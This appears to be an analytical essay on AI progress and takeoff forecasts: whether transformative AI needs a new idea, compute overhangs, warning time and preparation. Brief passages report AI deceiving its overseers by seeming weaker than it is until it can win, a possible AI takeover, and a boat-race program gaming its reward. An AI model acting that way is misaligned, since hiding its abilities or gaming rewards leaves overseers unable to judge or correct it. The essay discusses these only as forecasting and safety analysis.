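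In December 2026 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, maps its axis into itself. An internal version of Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace, in a five-page proof. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checked version of the proof and confirmed that it addresses the original question (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

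This proof also has a close precursor. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes how, on 5 November, Claude read an OpenAI construction for an easier problem, and on 14 November it had its own proof. Both build the operator from finite blocks, but OpenAI's construction keeps the blocks separate. Claude's proof links copies of the same block through small disturbances, and that change was enough to settle a question open for decades.

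### Recombination or a new principle?

Some of the year's results plainly combine known methods. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had combined several earlier results to raise the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Other results relied more on search. When an Anthropic model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said it was what he would expect of AI. He explained in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* that there are a great many polynomials to check and machines are good at checking them.

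After the Navier–Stokes result, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said that AI was not yet making the "leaps of creativity" that create new mathematics. The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) quotes him and Anima Anandkumar of Caltech, whose team tackled the Euler equations with a different kind of network. It didn't rely on earlier researchers' work, but people still had to design it. Two months after Abouzaid spoke, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Their proof is 17 million lines of code. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich accepts that the computer has checked the proof but says he doesn't understand it yet. Until people understand it, they can't tell whether it contains a new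 method or combines old ones on a huge scale.

The line between new ideas and new combinations of old ones is blurred. Schumpeter called all innovations new combinations, and the Wrights combined a century-old wing design with their own method of control. It is more useful to ask how far an AI system can get beyond what it has read. One sign of a new principle would be that mathematicians find an AI's technique useful for problems it wasn't made for, as they did with Martínez-Zoroa's, though this takes years to observe.

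A quicker test would be to withhold the idea from an AI system and see whether the system finds it. Kelly writes that nobody can prove an invention was inevitable without running history more than once. AI makes this partly possible. A developer could train a model only on texts from before 2021 and set 10,000 agents to work on fluids. If they arrived at something like Martínez-Zoroa's layers, that would be good evidence that scaling research can supply new principles. If they failed while agents with access to his dissertation succeeded, that would suggest the idea was the scarce input.

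### AI research done by AI

Mathematical research is unusually easy to scale because a computer can check each proof. AI research needs experiments, and its goals are often harder to define. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes work at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The failures were chosen because they could be measured, and small models take little compute to test, so the agents could try many ideas and keep those that worked.

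Models are much worse at choosing ideas before anyone has tested them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and the margin of error with 92 pairs is about ten points, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

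The value of good judgement in research depends on how much an experiment costs. Suppose one proposal in a hundred works. If a test costs $10, a laboratory can try all hundred for $1,000 and doesn't need good judgement. If each test takes a $1 million training run, the same search costs $100 million, and a researcher who can reject nine tenths of the bad proposals in advance saves almost $90 million. Adding AI researchers therefore helps most where tests are cheap. A new principle whose benefits appear only at large scale, as the transformer's mostly did, may be among the most expensive things to test.

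Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and the company attributed one new model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. AI can write most of the code without greatly speeding up research because programming is only part of the work. If programming takes 40 per cent of researchers' time, making it instantaneous speeds up the whole by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, and people still have to review the code. The October finding may already be out of date, because by late November, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu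 of Google DeepMind was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

### Do experiments set the limit?

A company with a million AI researchers would still have only so many chips on which to run their experiments. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the compute for experiments, both starting at 1. If each can stand in for the other fairly well, research output might be √(L × K), and a hundred times the labour gives ten times the output. If researchers are of little use without experiments, a better formula might be

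output = 1 ÷ (0.5/L + 0.5/K).

A hundred times the labour then gives less than twice the output, and no amount of further labour can take it past two.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tested which formula is closer to the truth, using data on spending and staff at leading AI companies. In their main analysis, labour and compute were good substitutes for each other. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the latest models, the two were hardly substitutes at all. Their data cover only a few companies, and the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

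Davidson has argued that scaling research can often produce new ideas, because abundant AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and make the code run faster, all without more chips. He also doubts that estimates from periods when labour and compute grew together apply to a world where labour has grown a thousandfold. The main evidence against him is the transformer, because a laboratory that tested it only at small scale might have abandoned it.

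The mathematical results and the alignment experiments can't settle this question, because proofs need no training runs and the alignment agents worked on small models. A direct test would give two similar teams the same chips, give one team many more AI researchers, and see which team finds methods that still work in the largest models.

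## What the argument implies for the arrival of transformative AI

People who agree that transformative AI needs a new idea draw opposite conclusions. Some think AI could change the world with almost no warning. Others think transformative AI is far off, or that the companies spending the most are on the wrong path. Several heads of laboratories also think an idea may be missing, but expect to find it using the computers they already have. The premise fits all these forecasts because it leaves open how hard the idea is to find and how much a crude version could do.

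### Sudden arrival

Yudkowsky expects little warning even if AI's abilities rise smoothly, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives two of his reasons. Governments can delay useful products such as self-driving cars for years, so AI may become very capable long before it has a comparable effect on the economy. An AI that intends to act against people also has a reason to seem weaker than it is until it can win. Neither reason depends on AI needing a new idea, and neither do his more recent warnings. In their 2025 book, he and Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like current methods.

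The forecast of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, depends much more heavily on a missing idea. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, but that AI built with a different, brain-like method will. His evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, which he regards as a largely uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units, though nobody knows how it works. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with a single brain design that nobody had to modify for each task, and Byrnes expects that a single AI design could do the same.

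He also expects the method to need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run an AI as capable as a person, and that the training would take a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten of the chips that AI companies buy by the thousand, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could finish the training in just over three weeks. A company that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations could train 5,000 such AIs with the same amount of computation.

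Byrnes thinks getting from the first impressive brain-like AI to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two years. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, but in his view imitation also limits them. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess. Most of the research would go into getting it to do anything useful, and further training would then make it more capable than people, perhaps before its developers had released a product. He guesses that this is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

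The brain proves that some method can do what people do, but it is weaker evidence that a small team could perfect the method within months of getting it to work. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, points out in a comment on the essay that language models have a simple core too. A 30-page guide could explain it, but getting from that core to today's models still took many years of research.

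Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain research aids, like a search engine or a programming tool. That looks wrong in mathematics after the results of 2026. He had used the Riemann hypothesis to argue that an elegant solution can stay undiscovered despite a large reward. A language model has since helped to prove it, but the proof is enormously long, so an elegant one, if one exists, is still undiscovered. A better method than language models could also still exist, even though his forecast about them has done badly.

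### Distant arrival, or the wrong path

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, was hitting a wall. Two months later Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" A commentary in Fortune (2025) quotes this remark as typical of the industry's faith in scaling. Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, and has long argued for explicit symbols and rules.

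The article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI publication Transformer, describes several start-ups looking for alternatives. Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to found one of them, compares a language model to a very dense net. More data and parameters make the mesh finer, but holes always remain, and he believes truly new ideas fall through them. He wants to join language models to a changeable map of concepts.

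Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects that language models predict raw data, one token at a time. His design, JEPA, compresses what it observes into a more abstract description, then predicts how that description will change. For example, when a cup slides off a table, it is useful to predict that the cup will fall, but not to predict every reflection on its surface. A robot using a version of JEPA learned to move objects it had not seen before. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to develop this approach.

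These researchers are right that current systems learn inefficiently. A learner driver in Florida needs 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far. This comparison overstates the gap, since a teenager has spent some sixteen years seeing and moving before the first lesson. Inefficient learning also matters less to a company that can afford the extra practice.

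The claim that language models cannot produce anything new has become harder to defend since they began solving famous open problems. Marcus could answer that developers paired them with proof-checking programs, which are symbolic systems of the kind he favours. Even if language models are a dead end, transformative AI need not be far off. Its arrival would depend on how soon people find an alternative, and investors are already spending billions on the search.

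### More research, or more of the same

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He says it is now time for research again, "just with big computers". In November 2025 he guessed that AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. According to the publication Transformer, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but gives a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

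Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been among the most confident that transformative AI does not require a major new idea. Since 2017 he has argued that clever methods matter much less than a few basic ingredients, chiefly compute, plenty of good data and a training goal that keeps working at larger sizes. In 2024 he wrote that AI better than Nobel prizewinners in most fields could arrive as early as 2026. In 2026 he publicly asked all the leading laboratories to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* However, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives methods a larger role, attributing most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. Amodei's position therefore makes most sense as a claim that no new principle is missing, though many smaller ideas are still to come.

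People often cite Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in support of scaling. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he reviewed seventy years of AI research and found that general methods that could use more computation had repeatedly beaten programs built on human knowledge, in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. This is good evidence against designing intelligence by hand, but it doesn't show that any particular design can be scaled all the way to AGI. Sutton himself called language models a dead end in 2025, arguing that they imitate what people have written instead of pursuing goals and learning from the results of their own actions.

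Sutton's former student David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has raised over a billion dollars to build AI that learns entirely from experience. His company is betting on a different method, but it could still use a great deal of compute.

### How an overhang grows

A late discovery can be more abrupt than an early one, because computers keep accumulating while researchers look for the method. If the available compute grows g-fold a year, a method that takes T years to find starts with gᵀ times as much as is available today. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, that gives:

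| Years until discovery | Compute available at discovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times today's |
| 2 | about 6 times |
| 5 | about 98 times |
| 10 | about 9,500 times |

If developers had the method today, the 98-fold increase would take them five years, and each year's models would give them some idea of what was coming. If they find it in five years, they can make the whole increase as quickly as they can adapt their software and finish training.

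The effect of a 98-fold increase in compute depends on the method. Greenblatt measures ability in standard deviations, which describe how widely people differ. He puts a skilled Go player 2 standard deviations above the typical player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above, a gap of 5.5. By his estimate, DeepMind's self-taught programs gained 2 to 4 standard deviations from each tenfold increase in compute. At 3 per tenfold increase, a 98-fold increase adds 6, enough to close the gap. But he expects only about 1.2 per tenfold increase when AI matches the best people more generally. At that rate, a 98-fold increase adds only 2.4, and closing the gap would take a 38,000-fold increase.

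Computers are also of limited use without suitable data. Transformer reports that companies building world models, systems that predict how their surroundings will change, are short of first-person video of everyday tasks. Some pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. AlphaFold 2 could draw on decades of published protein structures, but nobody has compiled anything comparable for housework.

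Large data centres can even make a new method's arrival more gradual, because developers can use it there while it is still inefficient. Suppose Byrnes is right that the finished method needs 2 × 10²² operations. A version a thousand times less efficient would need 2 × 10²⁵, about as much as GPT-4, and several companies can afford that. If its efficiency then improved sixfold a year, close to the recent rate for language models, it would take nearly four years to reach Byrnes's figure. Greenblatt makes this argument without these numbers. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also thinks developers would make an early version useful sooner by combining it with language models and imitation of human experts.

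This is a good reply, but it requires a company with a large data centre to try the crude version. If the method looks useless on small machines, its inventors may not be able to persuade anyone to do that. Byrnes's main answer is that he can't think of any obstacle that would let a brain-like AI do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. Poor compute efficiency seems to be a plausible one.

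### Gradual arrival

Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that weaker versions of transformative AI will come first and will already be valuable. He therefore expects the world to be very strange already just before superintelligent AI arrives. Yudkowsky disagrees, though the two mostly agree about what a superintelligent AI could do. Christiano never treated his forecast as certain. He gave a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance, which is large enough that anyone who accepts his view should still prepare for one.

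Transformative AI could arrive gradually without arriving late. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until AI is much safer and more secure. Yet if AI took over in 2027 and output then exploded, that would be a fast takeoff by his own 2018 definition, because world output would not first have completed a four-year doubling. Output now grows by about 2.8 per cent a year, and it would have to grow by 19 per cent a year to double in four years.

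Tom Davidson's 2023 model shows how progress without any missing idea could still be very fast. He assumes that AI's abilities rise continuously with effective compute. He measures takeoff from AI that could do 20 per cent of mental work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. His best guess is that the second needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. The time this takes depends on the growth rate:

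| Growth in effective compute | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 5.7 years |
| 22-fold a year | 3 years |
| 100-fold a year | 2 years |

Growth speeds up during takeoff because AI does more and more of the research. Davidson estimates that research goes about 1.8 times as fast when AI does 40 per cent of the tasks. He gave a 25 per cent chance that takeoff would last less than a year, 50 per cent for less than three years and 80 per cent for less than ten. In another post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

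The factor of 10,000 is the weakest part of the model. The human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests a smaller gap. But machines have taken over most of the work people did in 1700 and are still not close to doing all of today's work, which suggests that the last tasks may be far harder to automate than the first.

Davidson's central guess was that training AGI with 2020 methods would take 10³⁶ operations, and that training AI able to do a fifth of mental work would take about 10³². If methods have become three to six times more efficient each year since then, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 is equivalent to one of between 7 × 10²⁸ and 5 × 10³⁰ with 2020 methods, still at least 20 times too small to reach 10³². If the best models can already do a fifth of mental work, his central guess was too high. When he assumes that AGI requires 10³¹ operations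 instead, he raises the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year from 25 to 40 per cent.

Davidson's figures describe what AI could do, and its use may lag behind. Even if AI stays under human control and these abilities arrive within three years, he expects AI to take about ten years to spread through the economy, because businesses adapt slowly and workers and regulators resist.

### How long might the missing idea take?

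Alexander takes up the sceptics' premise in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post of May 2026. Suppose AGI needs another idea as important as the transformer, which was then nine years old. If today is a random moment between that idea and the next, the nine years so far are equally likely to be any fraction of the whole interval. The next idea comes within t years if they make up at least 9 ÷ (t + 9) of it, and the chance of that is

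1 − 9 ÷ (t + 9) = t ÷ (t + 9).

This is 3 ÷ 12, or 25 per cent, for three years and 50 per cent for nine. Alexander concludes that people who think language models can't become AGI should still take the next few years seriously.

The result depends on how big the missing idea is. The table applies the same formula to other advances on Alexander's list, using his dates.

| The missing idea is as important as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
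|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | about 20 years | 59 years |

LeCun wants to keep deep learning, so on his view the second or third row applies. Someone who thinks AI needs a change as basic as the first multilayer networks gets a forecast of decades. The two sides disagree about which row to use, and the formula can't determine that.

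It can also be badly wrong at a particular moment. In 1970 it would have given a 93 per cent chance that the next landmark would come within forty years, and by Alexander's dates that landmark took exactly forty. In 2016 it would have given a 25 per cent chance of a landmark within two years, and the transformer appeared a year later.

The formula also covers the arrival of only one idea, and AGI may need more. If it needs two, as Hassabis says it could, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding the other, the chance of having both within three years is about 6 per cent. The next great idea may solve some other problem instead. If half of such ideas lead to AGI, the chance from the single-idea formula falls from 25 per cent to about 12.

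Alexander thinks his estimate is too cautious, because the number of AI researchers is growing very fast and AI will soon join them. But ideas are also getting harder to find, which slows progress, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger for ideas of this size. He also expects a short delay between discovery and use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time building bigger systems, which now exist. This reasoning is reasonable for compute but less so for data, as the shortage of first-person video suggests.

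He also argues that a new method may not disturb the trend. Leading companies have little reason to risk one while language models keep improving. If progress stalls, they will spend a few months trying existing proposals, and then scaling will resume. The history of Go fits this, since programs based on tree search had stalled before neural networks improved them further. Branwen describes progress in general as a stack of S-curves, in which the trend continues only if the next curve arrives in time.

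The assumption that companies will wait is doubtful. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new designs. A reader on Astral Codex Ten objects that some abilities may be impossible to add later. An AI that keeps learning while in use may need a different design from the start, so the new method would begin well behind language models instead of starting at their level. Byrnes largely agrees, but thinks the new method would then overtake language models within two years.

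### What observers would see beforehand

The forecasts differ in what they lead people to expect before transformative AI arrives.

| View | What observers would see first | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Small demonstrations of a little-known method with few uses | Zero to two years |
| Yudkowsky | Impressive systems with limited effects on the economy | Possibly none that people recognise |
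| LeCun, Marcus | Language models stall on unfamiliar problems and another method passes them | Depends on the new method |
| Sutskever, Hassabis | Diminishing returns from size, then one or two ideas that speed progress up again | Unclear, but the computers are ready |
| Amodei | Steady gains across more and more kinds of work | Already under way |
| Christiano, Davidson | Large economic effects from weaker AI | Probably a few years, possibly months |

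The current trend comes closest to what Amodei expected. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. On harder new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach up to 27 hours. If growth continues at that rate, they would reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027, and more than a year of work by November 2028. Governments would then have little time to pass a law in response to a model, because one that can handle tasks twice as long would appear less than four months later.

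Sceptics can point to the tasks that are hardest to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had similarly cautioned about the 2024 acceleration, which it measured mostly in mathematics and programming. Still, METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these failures are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

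The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that the trend describes real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of the tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that improvement to sustain itself. He says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

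In early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027, because he thinks AI will soon do AI research as well as the best people. He changed his mind in about three months, which suggests that even close observers may get little advance notice.

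None of this evidence supports or undermines Byrnes's forecast, because he expects his method to attract little attention until shortly before it succeeds. That makes the forecast hard to refute, but it also means a smooth trend in language models is no reason to dismiss it.

### Warning time and preparation

If Byrnes is right, safety methods have to be ready while the new kind of AI still looks irrelevant. Limits on large data centres would achieve little, because by his estimate tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford the training. Developers also could not count on the new AI to help make itself safe. He thinks that by the time it was clever enough to contribute, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it than that safety work. He also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who are working on alternatives, since they can say they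 dislike language models too.

A change of method, even a slow one, could make existing safety work less useful. Language models pick up a rough version of human values from the text they imitate. In Transformer, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggests that the world may have "dodged a bullet" by building language models first. AI that learns only from rewards doesn't start with those values. For example, in an early OpenAI experiment, a program meant to win a boat race went round in circles collecting points instead. Developers who adopt a brain-like method for its efficiency may have to solve such problems again, with less time.

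If takeoff is gradual, it makes sense to put more effort into laws, institutions and company policy. Alexander notes the disadvantage that many companies and governments would shape the outcome and none would control it. The writer Raymond Arnold, whom he quotes as Raemon, finds this world potentially more frightening. Plans would go out of date as AI changed the situation, and fairly simple systems might cause a disaster before superintelligence arrived.

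The possibility of an overhang complicates proposals for a pause. If developers stopped large training runs for two years while the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would have about six times as much compute when they resumed, and they could use it all at once. OpenAI argued in 2023 that building AGI early could be safer because less unused compute would be available. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* finds the case for building early stronger than many people in AI safety assume. But this approach works only if companies don't build up the stock of chips themselves, and they are doing so as fast as they can. A pause that also limited chip production could avoid the problem. Neither policy would help much against a method that runs on gaming cards, since those chips already exist.

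Long forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI are less reassuring than they seem. If a safety measure takes five years to develop, Alexander's formula gives a 36 per cent chance that an idea as important as the transformer will arrive first. Byrnes adds that even a 25-year wait would justify starting now, as people do when they save for retirement. Mowshowitz considers it equally mistaken to rely on having time beyond 2027 and to adopt a plan that fails if AI takes longer.

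Companies can also decide in advance what to do when progress reaches a certain speed. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how Anthropic set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe it had reached that point. METR later estimated that progress had doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The public learned of these estimates in November, from a report in which Anthropic had blacked out most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure.
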